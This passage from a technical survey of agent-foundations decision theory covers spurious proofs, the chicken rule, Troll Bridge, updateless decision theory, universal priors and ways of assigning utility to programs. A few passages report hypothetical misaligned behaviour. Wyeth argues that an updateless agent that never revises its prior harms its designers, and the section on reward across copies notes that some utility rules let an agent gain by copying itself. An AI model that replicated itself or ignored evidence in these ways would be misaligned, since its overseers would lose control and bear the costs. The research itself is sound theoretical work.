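Benson-Tilsen then asks which search orders guarantee the best payoff in every world of this kind. For every action, the agent must begin its search with a payoff at least as high as any that could occur, or with a formal symbol for infinity. If it begins lower for some action, there is a world where that action has the highest payoff and the agent never takes it. An agent that begins with infinity behaves as if it had the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent could store infinity as that action's payoff. It would then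 choose an action with a stored payoff of infinity. No action has that payoff, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses an agent that meets this condition. The agent goes through a finite list of outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action that PA proves leads to each outcome, and returns the first one it finds. If PA proves that the agent will not take action a, then PA also proves that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent cannot return a, since that would make PA's proof wrong, so it must return another action that provably leads to the best outcome. It loses nothing by stopping at the first proof, because no later outcome on the list is better.

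### Searching every proof up to a limit

Slepnev's 2010 agent has no oracle and no chicken rule, but it goes through every proof up to its length limit before it chooses. Line 6 of the five-and-ten derivation fails for this agent, because it does not stop searching when it finds a proof that taking ten implies a utility of 0. If it had a short proof of A = five, it would go on to find proofs that taking ten implies a utility of 10, and also of a billion, and would take ten.

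An honest proof derives an action's payoff from how the world responds to that action. If the theory is sound, the agent receives the highest payoff it has found, which is at least as high as the best payoff with an honest proof within the limit. If the search stops at the first proof for each action, this guarantee fails and the agent may get five dollars, as in the derivation above.

An exhaustive search can also miss the better action if the proof of that action's payoff is too long. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before it pays the ten dollars. The proof that taking five pays 5 can leave this calculation out, but the proof that taking ten pays 10 has to include it and may exceed the length limit. If it does, the agent takes five dollars on the basis of a correct proof.

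#### A proof that makes itself true

Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, constructed an agent that fails because it accepts a proof from elsewhere. He credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory. With some names changed, the world program is:

```
world():
    return 5 if agent(supplier()) = 1, otherwise 10
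```

The program supplier() gives the agent a proof. The agent checks whether the proof is valid and whether it shows that some action a leads to a payoff u while every other action leads to at most u. If so, the agent returns a. Otherwise, it tries to solve the problem by other means.

Let X be the sentence "if the agent returns 1, the payoff is 5, and if it returns anything else, the payoff is at most 5". In Slepnev's example, supplier() searches through all proofs until it finds one of X, then passes it to the agent. If X is provable, supplier() will find the proof, the agent will accept it and return 1, and the payoff will be 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. This reasoning uses only the code of the programs, so PA can prove □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. The agent therefore receives a valid proof that action 1 is best,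 returns 1, and gets 5, even though any other action would have earned it 10.

Checking that proofs are valid is therefore not enough to protect an agent, because its action can depend on which valid proofs it considers. Slepnev notes that this can happen without a malicious supplier of proofs. An agent might take the seemingly harmless shortcut of looking first at actions likely to have short proofs. If the world runs a long calculation before returning the payoff of 10, the agent could then find the spurious proof for action 1 before the genuine proof for action 2. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action.

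### Actions as sentences of arithmetic

In his later post as cousin_it, Slepnev replaced programs with sentences. A sentence A stands for an action, which the agent takes if A is true, and a sentence o stands for the outcome it wants. The agent's rule is:

$$A\leftrightarrow\Box(A\rightarrow o)$$

A is true exactly when PA proves that A implies o. This equivalence can be written in provability logic, a modal logic that adds the operator □, read here as "PA proves", to ordinary logic. A solution is called a fixed point because A appears on both sides of the equivalence. A solution exists because A occurs on the right side only inside □. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means "PA is inconsistent", which is false.

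| Outcome o | Solution for A | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | A and o are true |
| False | □⊥ | A and o are false |
| A | True | A and o are true |
| Not A | □⊥ | A is false and o is true |

If o is true, "A implies o" is a logical truth, so PA proves it and A is true. The same holds if o is A, since PA can prove that A implies A.

If o is false, "A implies o" means "not A", and the rule becomes A ↔ □(not A). Suppose A is true. Then PA proves "not A". But A is equivalent to the claim that a certain proof exists, and PA proves every true claim of this kind, since the proof can be checked within PA. So PA also proves A and is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including "not A", which would make A true. A is therefore equivalent to □⊥, and because PA is consistent, A is false.

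If o is "not A", the sentence "A implies not A" again reduces to "not A", so the solution is the same, but this time the agent gets the outcome it wants by not acting. The outcome o is true in every row except the second, where no action could help.

#### Several actions

To allow for more actions and outcomes, Slepnev uses several sentences for the agent's actions and several for the outcomes. Each combination of true and false among the action sentences is a possible choice, and the agent ranks the combinations of outcomes. There are finitely many sentences of the form "if this choice, then these outcomes". The agent finds all of these that PA proves and makes the choice paired with the best combination of outcomes. It breaks ties by a fixed alphabetical order and makes a default choice if PA proves none of the sentences.

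Slepnev's example has two action sentences, a₁ and a₂, and the agent wants "a₁ and not a₂" to be true. PA proves that making a₁ true and a₂ false gives this outcome. Any other choice would make that sentence false, so a sound theory cannot lead the agent to choose differently. The agent therefore makes a₁ true and a₂ false.

Slepnev first wrote that this design makes spurious implications unprovable. Fallenstein corrected him with another version of the five-and-ten choice. Suppose taking ten comes before taking five in the order that breaks ties. PA proves that taking ten leads to the best outcome. It can also prove that the agent will choose ten, since no outcome ranks higher and ten wins any tie. PA therefore proves that the agent will not take five, and so proves the spurious implication that taking five pays 10. The agent finds this implication but still takes ten.

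Fallenstein concluded that either the agent gets the best possible outcome or it finds no spurious implications. Slepnev agreed and changed the post to claim only that such implications never lead to a worse outcome.

### Lower bounds and the implicit chicken rule

Slepnev's rule for several actions needs a finite list of outcomes. Demski's universal prior allows infinitely many, so his agent searches for lower bounds on utility within a time limit. In his comment on cousin_it's post, he observes that this search already contains a sort of chicken rule. If the agent proves that it will not take action a, it can then prove that a implies a utility of at least 10, a million, or any other number it can write down. The agent then ranks a above any alternative whose bound was not proved this way, so it takes a.

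With a sound theory, this never happens, for the same reason as in Slepnev's second lemma. The time limit must leave room for the few extra steps needed to derive a very high bound for a from "the agent will not take a". Otherwise, the agent might prove that it will not take a, run out of time before deriving the bound, and choose something else.

The protection remains if the designer also caps the bounds that the agent considers, provided the cap is at least as high as the highest possible utility. A proof that the agent will not take action a would raise the bound for a to the cap. The agent would then have to take another action with a proven bound at the cap. That action would bring the highest possible utility, so the spurious bound would do no harm, as in Fallenstein's result.

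A lower cap gives a weaker guarantee. In the five-and-ten problem with a cap of 4, both actions reach a proven bound of 4, and the agent may break the tie by taking five instead of ten. The agent still receives at least the cap or the best honest bound, whichever is lower, but it can miss out on any utility above the cap. Benson-Tilsen's condition on search orders similarly requires the first payoff tried to be high enough. If utility has no upper limit, no finite cap is high enough for every world.

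### Troll Bridge

An agent can avoid the five-and-ten error and still reason strangely about itself. Demski gives an example in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay. Staying has utility 0. Crossing has utility 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if PA is inconsistent, because a troll then blows up the bridge. In the story, the troll punishes agents that cross "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic.

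With suitable rules for ties, an agent that searches outcomes from best to worst crosses exactly if PA proves that crossing pays 10. The following argument takes place inside PA:

1. Assume that PA proves crossing pays −10, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA also proves that crossing pays 10. Since the payoff cannot be both, PA proves that the agent does not cross.
3. PA can also confirm that the agent has a proof that crossing pays 10, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
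4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing pays −10.

The agent stays and gets 0. Demski objects to its reasoning, which makes it certain that the bridge would explode if the agent crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not object to the choice itself, because the agent cannot prove that its logic is consistent and has no way to weigh the risk.

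An agent that searches for lower bounds makes the same choice for a simpler reason. It can easily prove that crossing yields at least −10 and that staying yields at least 0, but it cannot prove that crossing yields more than 0. If it found such a proof, it would cross, and PA could confirm this by following the agent's run. PA would then prove that the bridge does not explode and therefore that PA is consistent, which Gödel's result rules out. The bound of −10 is true whether or not the bridge would explode, so this agent can decide without reaching the strange conclusion. It still gives up a gain of 10 because of a danger that hardly any mathematician believes is real. A prior over programs does not help, because it assigns weights to programs and gives no probability to an unproved statement of arithmetic.

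Demski shows that assigning probabilities to logical statements can make the problem worse. His probabilistic agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, a version of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility and stays if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. A similar argument using Löb's theorem makes the agent certain that crossing would end in an explosion. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing raised it by 10. Demski adds, without giving the proof, that a learning agent based on logical induction (a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements) might cross safely many times and then stop when it finds the argument.

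A commenter thought the proof-based agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, so it must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. Demski accepted this description but doubted that it justifies the conclusion. A chess player evaluating a move should work out what follows on the board, without assuming that she must have gone mad to play it. Otherwise, she might reject a good move only because she expects not to make it.

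The commenter's argument explains why the proof is valid. Demski questions whether a valid proof of this kind should count as a reason to act, and the probabilistic version supports him, because in that version the agent gives up a large gain to avoid a negligible loss. He sees no easy fix. All his examples of Troll Bridge depend on some version of the chicken rule, but without that rule agents are exposed to the much more common spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind. He also allows that the problem may be too hard to solve, in which case agents will have to remain vulnerable to it.

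### Proof length and counterfactuals

Valid reasoning about an action's consequences often follows directly from the world's code, while spurious proofs also rely on reasoning about the agent's own behavior, which makes them longer. This suggests that an agent could tell the two apart by length. Garrabrant conjectured that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not ψ", then ψ really would happen if φ were true.

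Eisenstat refuted this conjecture in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. In his example, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Much as in Troll Bridge, PA proves that action 1 yields 0. PA has no proof that action 1 yields anything else, so the conjecture implies that the agent would have received 0 if it had taken action 1. But PA is consistent, so the natural answer is 10.

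Eisenstat also considers an agent that searches only proofs up to length n, to address the objection that this compares a short proof with one that does not exist. The misleading proof that action 1 yields 0 then has a length of at most about log n. PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10, by following the agent's whole run, but every such proof is longer than n, so raising the limit widens the gap.

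Eisenstat traces the fault to an inference from the action back to its cause. The proof assumes that the agent takes action 1 and infers that the agent's search must have succeeded. The inference is valid, but people who ask what would happen if they acted differently usually hold the causes of their action fixed and follow only its effects. Causal models do this by cutting the links between an action and its causes. Eisenstat's example shows that there was not yet a good equivalent for logical facts.

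Later attempts kept proof length as a guide. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the conjecture, based on a distance between statements, but an update reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well. *Counterfactual Induction* defines counterfactuals by proof length and modifies logical induction to assign values to what happens in impossible worlds. These values do not obey the ordinary rules of probability, so the post introduces a more general notion called valuations.

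## A prior over all programs in place of an environment

The agents in these examples know the code of the one world they act in. An agent that doesn't know which program computes its universe has to consider many candidates, and Demski's agent considers every program.

Let u(p) be the utility that the designer gives program p, a number that depends on what happens when p runs. Multiplying each utility by the program's weight and adding up the results gives:

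$$V=\sum_{p}2^{-\ell(p)}\,u(p)$$

If every utility lies between 0 and 1, so does V, since the weights add up to at most 1. A universe with a coin toss can be represented in the sum by two programs of equal length, one for heads and one for tails.

V is a single fixed number, not a function of the agent's action. It replaces the payoff that Slepnev's world() returns. Some programs in the sum contain the agent, and what happens in them depends on its output, so "agent() = 1" can imply something about V. The agent therefore searches for proofs of statements of the form "agent() = a implies V ≥ b".

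Adding up utilities program by program limits the preferences an agent can have. Dai's theory allows preferences over whole lists of execution histories, one for each program. Someone might want a certain symphony to exist in at least one program and not care how many others contain it. V cannot represent this preference because it is a sum in which each program's utility is independent of what happens in the others.

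AIXI also weights programs by their length, but its programs read actions and print percepts. In V, the program p takes no input, and it doesn't need to print percepts because u can depend on anything that happens when p runs. V has none of AIXI's numbered cycles. A program may contain a clock, or several agents that decide at different times, but the formula doesn't mention them. AIXI learns by dropping programs that contradict its record, whereas V keeps every program.

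The formula also omits AIXI's maximizations over future actions. If an anvil destroys the agent's computer in some program, the rest of that program runs without the agent, and the formula supplies no further actions.

### Observations without a channel

An agent() with no input does the same thing in every program. To respond to what it sees, the agent needs an input x that contains its memories and sensory data, as in Dai's theory. A program provides x, without an input channel, if it contains a computation provably equal to agent(x).

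Suppose a program simulates a planet with a robot on it. The robot's camera turns a scene into a string of bits, x, and its computer runs the agent's code on x. The program's code already determines what the robot does if agent(x) = a, so nobody has to label the camera as an input device. The same program may run the agent on many inputs, at different times and places, while other programs don't run it on any.

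The agent must therefore choose a policy, a function that gives an action for every possible input. Dai's original theory, now called UDT 1, did not work this way. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both that version and its successor, UDT 1.1. A UDT 1 agent receives an input and compares the outputs it could return on that input. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies f before it considers its input:

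$$EU(f)=\sum_{E}M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

E is a list of execution histories, one for each program, and U(E) is its utility (U is not the universal machine here). M(f, E) is the probability that Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine assigns to E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility and then returns f*(x).

Demski's comment describes only a choice between actions. One can extend his design to policies by letting the agent search for proofs that implementing a policy f implies V ≥ b. But the number of policies grows very fast. With two actions and 10-bit inputs, there are 1,024 possible inputs and more than 10^308 policies.

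Dai changed his theory because of a coordination problem. One program calls both agent(1) and agent(2), and each call must return A or B. Each gets $10 if the outputs differ and nothing if they match. Assuming that agent(1) = A doesn't determine what agent(2) returns, so an agent that considers one input at a time may find no proof of a payoff above zero for either output. If both calls then return the same default output, they get nothing. A bonus for returning A on 1 and B on 2 would not help, because the agent would still lack a proof.

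A policy fixes both outputs, so the proof becomes easy. Two policies earn $20 in total, but both calls run the same search and break ties in the same way, so they choose the same policy. In a forum discussion, one participant showed that UDT 1 can also succeed if its mathematical intuition assigns suitable probabilities. Another objected that such probabilities build in the desired answer and that the same method could justify any action.

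### When a policy agrees with conditioning

Suppose two programs contain the agent. P is 2 bits long and has weight 1/4, and Q is 3 bits long and has weight 1/8. In P, the agent sees a red light, and the utility is 4 if it goes left and 0 if it goes right. In Q, it sees a blue light, and the utility is 0 for left and 6 for right. The agent's choice doesn't affect how much the other programs add to V, so the table leaves them out. The last column of the table is for a changed version of P.

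| Action on red | Action on blue | V | V with a predictor in P |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 1 | 2 |
| left | right | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| right | left | 0 | 1 |
| right | right | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the original case, the best policy is to go left on red and right on blue. An agent that conditions on its input does the same, since red rules out Q and left is best in P, while blue rules out P and right is best in Q. The two methods agree because V splits into one part that depends only on the action on red and another that depends only on the action on blue, so choosing the best policy means choosing the best action for each input separately.

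Without the lights, the agent would have to do the same thing in both programs. Left would give 1 and right 0.75 because P has the greater weight, so the agent would choose left.

Dai's example of learning works in the same way. An urn contains five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. A logarithmic score rewards it for accurate probabilities. Dai asks which policy gets the best average score over every order in which the balls could come out. Under the best policy, the agent always states the share of red balls among those left, so it starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red. These are the probabilities that Bayesian updating would give, although the agent never removes an order from consideration.

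If P contains a predictor that adds 4 to P's utility when it works out that the agent would go left on seeing blue, the best policy becomes going left on both colors. Going left on blue lowers utility by 6 in Q, or 0.75 after weighting, but raises it by 4 in P, or 1 after weighting. An agent that rules out P on seeing blue goes right, so it implements the second policy in the table and V is only 1.75.

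This agent rules out P because the light there is red. But the predictor's calculation in P is a computation equal to agent(blue), so by the definition above the agent also sees blue in P. An agent that took this into account would keep both programs when it sees blue, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Going left would then gain 8/3 on average and going right 2, so it would go left. To condition on an observation, one must therefore decide which computations count as the agent seeing something. The policy calculation depends only on how the utilities vary with the agent's outputs.

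Dai's own example is counterfactual mugging. An agent with $100 faces a coin toss. On heads, someone asks it to hand over the $100. On tails, it receives $10,000 if a predictor concludes that it would have paid on heads. An agent that pays on heads ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses always has $100. An agent that learns the coin came up heads and then considers only that case will refuse.

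### Nesov's version of AIXI

Nesov proposed combining these ideas with AIXI to remove what he saw as its errors about copies. One error was AIXI's defection against its twin, and another was double counting. In his example of double counting, a coin toss leads to one agent in one branch and a huge number of identical agents in the other. AIXI's environment programs describe the percepts of one agent, so AIXI can count the crowded branch once for every copy, making it outweigh the other branch. V includes each program once, however many copies of the agent it contains.

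How much AIXI overcounts is debatable. An environment program must also specify which copy's percepts it prints, and picking one copy out of a million takes about 20 extra bits. Those bits reduce the program's weight by a factor of about a million, which roughly offsets the effect of having a million copies.

In Nesov's sketch, the agent chooses a policy under a universal prior, as in UDT 1.1, but reward remains part of what it observes. The agent considers only world programs that contain it, which Nesov takes to mean programs whose history depends on its policy. For each of these programs, it finds the reward that the policy would bring.

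This last step is a problem when one program contains several copies of the agent with different observations, because the same policy may earn them different rewards. Nesov did not know what utility such a world should have and suggested that the idea of reinforcement learning may break down there. Demski avoids the question by assigning utility to the whole program.

Another participant asked how an uncomputable agent could find itself in a computable universe. Nesov answered that his construction defines which action an agent should take and need not be an agent itself. The same participant objected that, from outside, an action the agent rejects can appear to bring a billion dollars or a trillion, because the premise that the agent takes it is false. Nesov thought the calculation made sense only from the agent's own point of view, but he did not formalize this. Demski's agent is computable,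 and its limited proof search gives it such a point of view.

### What the weights mean

In V, each weight appears only multiplied by a utility. A program with weight 1/4 and utility 4 contributes 1, and so does a program with weight 1/8 and utility 8. Two designers can therefore disagree about how probable a world is and how good it is, and still build the same agent. The meaning of the weights matters when someone chooses them or decides whether evidence should change them.

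In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four interpretations. On the most common one, a single world is real and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. Dai objects that it seems arbitrary which world is real, and that most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would be very lucky to exist. On another interpretation, all worlds are real and the weights are a person's beliefs about which one she is in. Before observing anything, she has no reason to favor one world, yet the weights cannot all be equal.

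Worlds might also be real to different degrees, but nobody has any information about what sets those degrees. Dai leans towards a fourth interpretation, in which all worlds are real and a world's weight is how much someone cares about it. These weights are also arbitrary, but he finds arbitrariness easier to accept in values than in beliefs.

A commenter objected that people would then be free to care only about worlds where their wishes come true. The reply was that people don't actually care this way. Someone convinced that all possible worlds are real would probably not put all her money into lottery tickets, which suggests that she already cares more about simple worlds. This is a claim about what people want, so it cannot show that anyone ought to use 2^(−ℓ(p)) as a weight.

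The sum also leaves out any universe that no program can compute. *Probabilities are not the right concept* repeats a question from Dai about an alien civilization that has proved trustworthy and now says it owns a halting oracle. A prior over programs gives this claim no chance of being true. On the caring interpretation, an agent that uses V does not care what happens in such a universe.

### The choice of universal machine

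Dai points out that the choice of universal machine is information, which a state of total ignorance should not contain. The choice matters little for prediction, because it can add only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) found no such limit for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, AIXI has two possible actions and cares only about its first m steps. Each program on the new machine begins with m arbitrary bits, and the machine reverses the agent's action at every step where the bit is 1. All patterns of reversal have equal weight, so on average the agent's actions make no difference to its percepts, and every policy is optimal. They call this machine unnatural, since even its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps, but they see no prospect of an accepted definition of a natural one.

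V is just as sensitive. In the example with the predictor, suppose another machine shortens Q by one bit and leaves P unchanged, so that both have weight 1/4. Going left on both colors still gives 2, but going left on red and right on blue now gives 2.5, so the agent now goes right on blue instead of left. Without the predictor, the same change would not affect its actions.

A badly chosen machine can even force the agent to follow any given policy π. Let the programs 0 and 10 both compute a small world whose utility is 1 if the agent implements π and 0 otherwise. Every other program consists of 11 followed by a program for the old machine. The new machine is still universal, but this world has weight 3/4. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, following π gives an expected utility of at least 3/4, and any other policy gives at most 1/4.

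A bad prior can also trap AIXI in a fixed policy, but AIXI would learn its mistake if it deviated from that policy once and nothing bad happened. An agent that maximizes V would not change its policy even then, because no observation changes the weights.

### Wyeth's case against building such agents

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, argues that designers should instead want an agent that updates, at least until it is smarter and knows more than they do. He describes updateless policies as a kind of bargaining between universes that have no causal contact, in which the agent accepts a loss (a "tax") in this universe for a benefit in another universe that may not exist.

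In the example with the predictor, suppose the designers live in Q and know it. The agent sees blue, goes left, and gives up 6 to gain 4 in P. An agent that conditioned on the blue light would have got the 6.

Wyeth accepts that committing to a policy in advance can be worthwhile. In his example, a perfect predictor tosses a coin and offers the agent $10 on tails. On heads, it pays $1,000, but only if the agent would have refused the $10. Refusing is worth $500 on average and taking the money only $5, so a capable agent would rewrite itself to refuse if it could before the toss. Supporters of UDT conclude that one might as well build the agent that way from the start. Wyeth replies that the agent has a reason to stop updating on future evidence, but no strong reason to ignore what it already knows. If it hears of the offer only after seeing tails, taking the $10 seems to be its best option.

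Wyeth expects agents that commit too early to perform poorly in the actual world. Hutter's work, by contrast, focuses on agents that eventually do well in whatever environment they are in. If an updateless agent became powerful anyway, Wyeth would consider this an alignment failure, because the agent would never revise its prior in response to evidence and its designers would suffer the consequences. Designers who accepted UDT themselves would be safe only if their priors nearly matched the agent's, and he doubts that there is one objective prior. He had argued in an earlier post, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, that demanding consistency can conflict with learning.

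How much an agent would give up in such trades is unclear. Wyeth grants that opportunities for them may not arise, and he thinks the real world contains essentially no problems like Newcomb's. If no program reacts to what the agent would do on other inputs, choosing a policy gives the same actions as conditioning. A universal prior does include programs that react in this way, and one that is 30 bits shorter than our universe's program has about a billion times its weight. But such a program must contain the agent's code, or a process that produces something equivalent, which makes it longer. A proof-based agent must also prove that a policy gains something elsewhere before it can count that gain in the policy's favor.

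Whether the payment is a loss depends on what the weights mean. If only one world is real, designers who know they live in Q gain nothing from an improvement in P. If the weights express how much the designers care about each program, the payment gives them what they want. Dai suggested that an agent's preferences should by default cover all mathematical structures, since nobody can rule out that they all exist. Wyeth says we care only about this universe, and most people who pay for an AI system would probably agree.

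Wyeth doesn't reject updateless reasoning altogether. He recommends that anyone who wants to adopt it start from recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know at the time. Before building the agent, designers could likewise adjust the weights to fit what they know, then let the agent choose a policy from there. This would answer most of his objection, but it is hard to do without a percept channel. AIXI can require an environment program's output to start with the record of past percepts. If the record only has to appear somewhere in the output, a very short program that prints every finite string in turn would pass. The designers would therefore have to specify where the record must appear, which Demski's design was meant to make unnecessary.

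## Assigning utility to programs

AIXI's designer doesn't have to define what makes a universe good, because each percept contains a reward. In V, the designer must supply a rule, u, that gives every program a utility. Demski calls this step non-obvious.

Suppose the designer wants the universe to contain diamonds. One program simulates every atom but prints nothing. Another stores the same atoms in compressed form. A third uses a shortcut to calculate how many diamonds there would be, without simulating any atoms. A rule that checks only printed output misses the diamonds in the first program, and a rule that looks for a fixed pattern of bits in memory misses those in the second. It is unclear whether the third program contains any diamonds. A rule that accepts every encoding accepts too much, since a contrived decoder can turn even the successive values of a counter into a history full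 of diamonds.

### Execution histories

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai defines utility on execution histories, the complete records of what programs do as they run. This looks easy in his examples because he wrote the programs and knew which variable to read. In counterfactual mugging, utility is the final value of a variable in the world program called AI_balance. The urn program adds up the agent's scores in a variable called score.

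The universal prior also covers programs that nobody wrote. One might store a balance in a single memory cell, another might spread it over thousands, and most have no balance. An execution history also records how a program calculates, so two programs can simulate the same planet and have very different histories. Unless u detects the planet in both histories, the agent will care which algorithm the universe uses. Dai considers it a major open problem to translate preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about programs.

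A commenter on Dai's post compared the task to using engineering software, which can predict how a building will behave because people can enter the plan and the laws of mechanics. People cannot enter their own preferences in this way because they cannot state them in full, even though they act on them.

### Reward wherever the agent runs

Nesov's version of AIXI avoids the translation by keeping reward in the agent's input. If a program runs agent(x), and x includes a reward of 0.8, the program's utility is 0.8. The designer needs to find only the agent and its input in the program, not diamonds. Nesov left open how to combine the rewards of several copies of the agent. For example, it is unclear whether a policy that leads to one copy with a reward of 0.8 is better than one that leads to two copies with rewards of 1 and 0.4.

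| Rule for several copies | Utility with one copy | Utility with two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Best-off copy | 0.8 | 1 |
| Worst-off copy | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The choice of rule decides which policy is better. Some rules also let the agent raise its utility by copying itself. Under the sum, it could run many copies of itself on inputs that contain high rewards, and under the best-off rule one such copy would be enough. Nesov did not count this as a flaw, since reinforcement learners are built to seek reward, but it would be a flaw for a designer who wanted diamonds instead.

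### Utility defined by axioms

Nesov also proposed a more general scheme in which the world need not be a program. It adds two symbols to the agent's theory, A for the agent's action and U for its utility, along with axioms that define them. Nesov calls the definition of U the agent's preference. The agent still looks for proofs that A = a implies U = u.

For example, suppose an agent chooses which of two programs to start, and U is 10 if the chosen program runs forever and 0 if it stops. No algorithm can compute this utility for every program, but the axioms still define it. If program 1 is a simple infinite loop and program 2 stops after ten steps, the agent can easily prove that A = 1 implies U = 10 and that A = 2 implies U = 0.

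These implications give the agent a utility function in the usual sense. Nesov defines it as a function F for which the agent can prove that F(A) = U and can prove a definite value of F(a) for every possible action a. Without the second condition, a function that returns U for every action would qualify, but it would be useless for comparing actions. F is unique on the possible actions, for the same reason that each action in Newcomb's problem has only one provable payoff.

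The agent derives how utility depends on the action, so the designer doesn't have to write that down. But someone still has to write the axioms. The formula for V is one possible definition of U, and it contains the same unexplained u.

### Kosoy's intelligence metrics

Vanessa Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when Filan (2022) interviewed her in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. In earlier work, she defined "updateless intelligence metrics", which score an agent's code q by the utility one can expect from the decision to create it:

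$$I_U(q)=\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathbb{E}_L[\,U(Y(D))\mid Q(X(T))=q\,]\big]\;\Big|\;N\Big]$$

X is an ideal universe in which the agent's hardware always works according to its specification, N. Y is the physical universe, where an anvil can crush the hardware. T is a random program that computes X, and D is a random program that computes Y. Both are weighted by length, and T must fit N. Q reads the agent's code from X. The only link between the universes is logical. 𝔼_L is an expectation based on randomly chosen proofs about the utility of Y if the code in X is q.

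An earlier version had no separate ideal universe, and the agent updated on a model of its own hardware. If the agent then discovered even a small early violation of that model, it lost all grounds for trusting its own mind. For example, an agent might model its brain in terms of particle physics and then find out that it is a simulation at the level of molecules.

U has to give a value to any Y that a program can compute because, as *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* explains, an agent that decides by calculating utilities must be able to evaluate every reality it can conceive. Kosoy uses the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change by a fixed rule, to show how to extend a narrow utility function. Suppose the agent wants gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. The designer chooses a decoder that turns any Y into a history of the grid. U then counts gliders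 in the regions that follow the rule and adds a separate value, which may be zero, for cells that break it.

Kosoy argues that the choice of decoder matters little. If a universe contains the Game of Life in another simple encoding, a slightly longer program computes the same universe and translates it into the chosen encoding. However, the longer the translator, the less weight that universe gets. The designer must also know the exact laws of a universe in which the valued things exist. If real physics follows other laws, the decoder may find no region that counts toward utility.

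### An agent made of bits

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), also score agents from outside, but they have no ideal universe. Their environment can be pictured as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape as working memory and can overwrite any of it, and nothing else computes the agent. The designer chooses only the initial contents, π₁, up to a maximum length. Writing W for the value, to avoid confusion with V, the definition is:

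$$W(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+W(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π_t is the content of the tape at step t, and ρ gives the probability of each possible next content. The utility u lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the tape's history so far. The weights γ_t sum to 1. The formula contains no actions or percepts. The best agent is the initial string with the highest value.

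In Orseau and Ring's example, u is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the agent, its "heart", stays intact, and 0 after that. If the time steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a heart that lasts two steps gives a total utility of 3/4. If the environment is the Game of Life, gliders from outside could destroy the heart, so the best initial pattern has to avoid them. The pattern doesn't have to contain a description of u.

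This approach also avoids self-reference. Slepnev's agent has to reason about its own output, whereas Orseau and Ring compute each candidate's value and select the best. They conclude that the programmers make the only genuine choice, at the start.

After the first step, the part of the environment that u reads can grow to include all of it, so u could count live cells everywhere and depend on as much of the universe as Demski's utility can. But the designer must know where the agent's first bits are, which Demski's design does not require. Orseau and Ring admit they "greatly lack insight" into ρ, the universe we live in. If ρ is a mixture of all computable environments, the same bits can mean different things in different environments, so the designer again has to find a way to recognize what matters.

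### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Alexander Appel, 2021) bases utility on the computations that the physical world runs, instead of on physical states. Theories of physics differ on what states exist. An agent that wants paperclips might predict best by modeling the world as quantum fields, and that model doesn't define a paperclip.

If a designer adds a translation from each theory's states into paperclips, some absurd hypotheses become short, such as one in which a constant of nature doubles when every paperclip is red. AIXI has a similar problem with percepts. "Every pixel of the camera is black" is a simple condition on percepts but a very complicated one on atoms, so AIXI gives too much weight to the hypothesis that throwing a towel over the camera will change the laws of physics.

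#### Beliefs about physics and computation

For a finite list of programs, Γ is the set of all possible combinations of their outputs. For one program that outputs 0 or 1, Γ is {0, 1}, and for ten such programs it has 1,024 members. Kosoy and Appel call each member a computational universe. A hypothesis describes which computational universes y can occur with which physical states x.

Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over pairs of y and x. Infra-Bayesianism, the underlying theory of belief, evaluates each policy by its worst expected loss over the set, where loss is the opposite of utility. An agent can therefore leave a program's output completely open, assigning no particular probabilities to 0 and 1. In the discussion under the post, Kosoy explains that the theory needs this because, with a single distribution, the answer to "is the universe running 2 + 2?" would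 always be yes. She adds that an agent inside the universe cannot have a full description of something larger than itself, so it cannot expect the truth to be among its exact hypotheses.

#### Which computations the world runs

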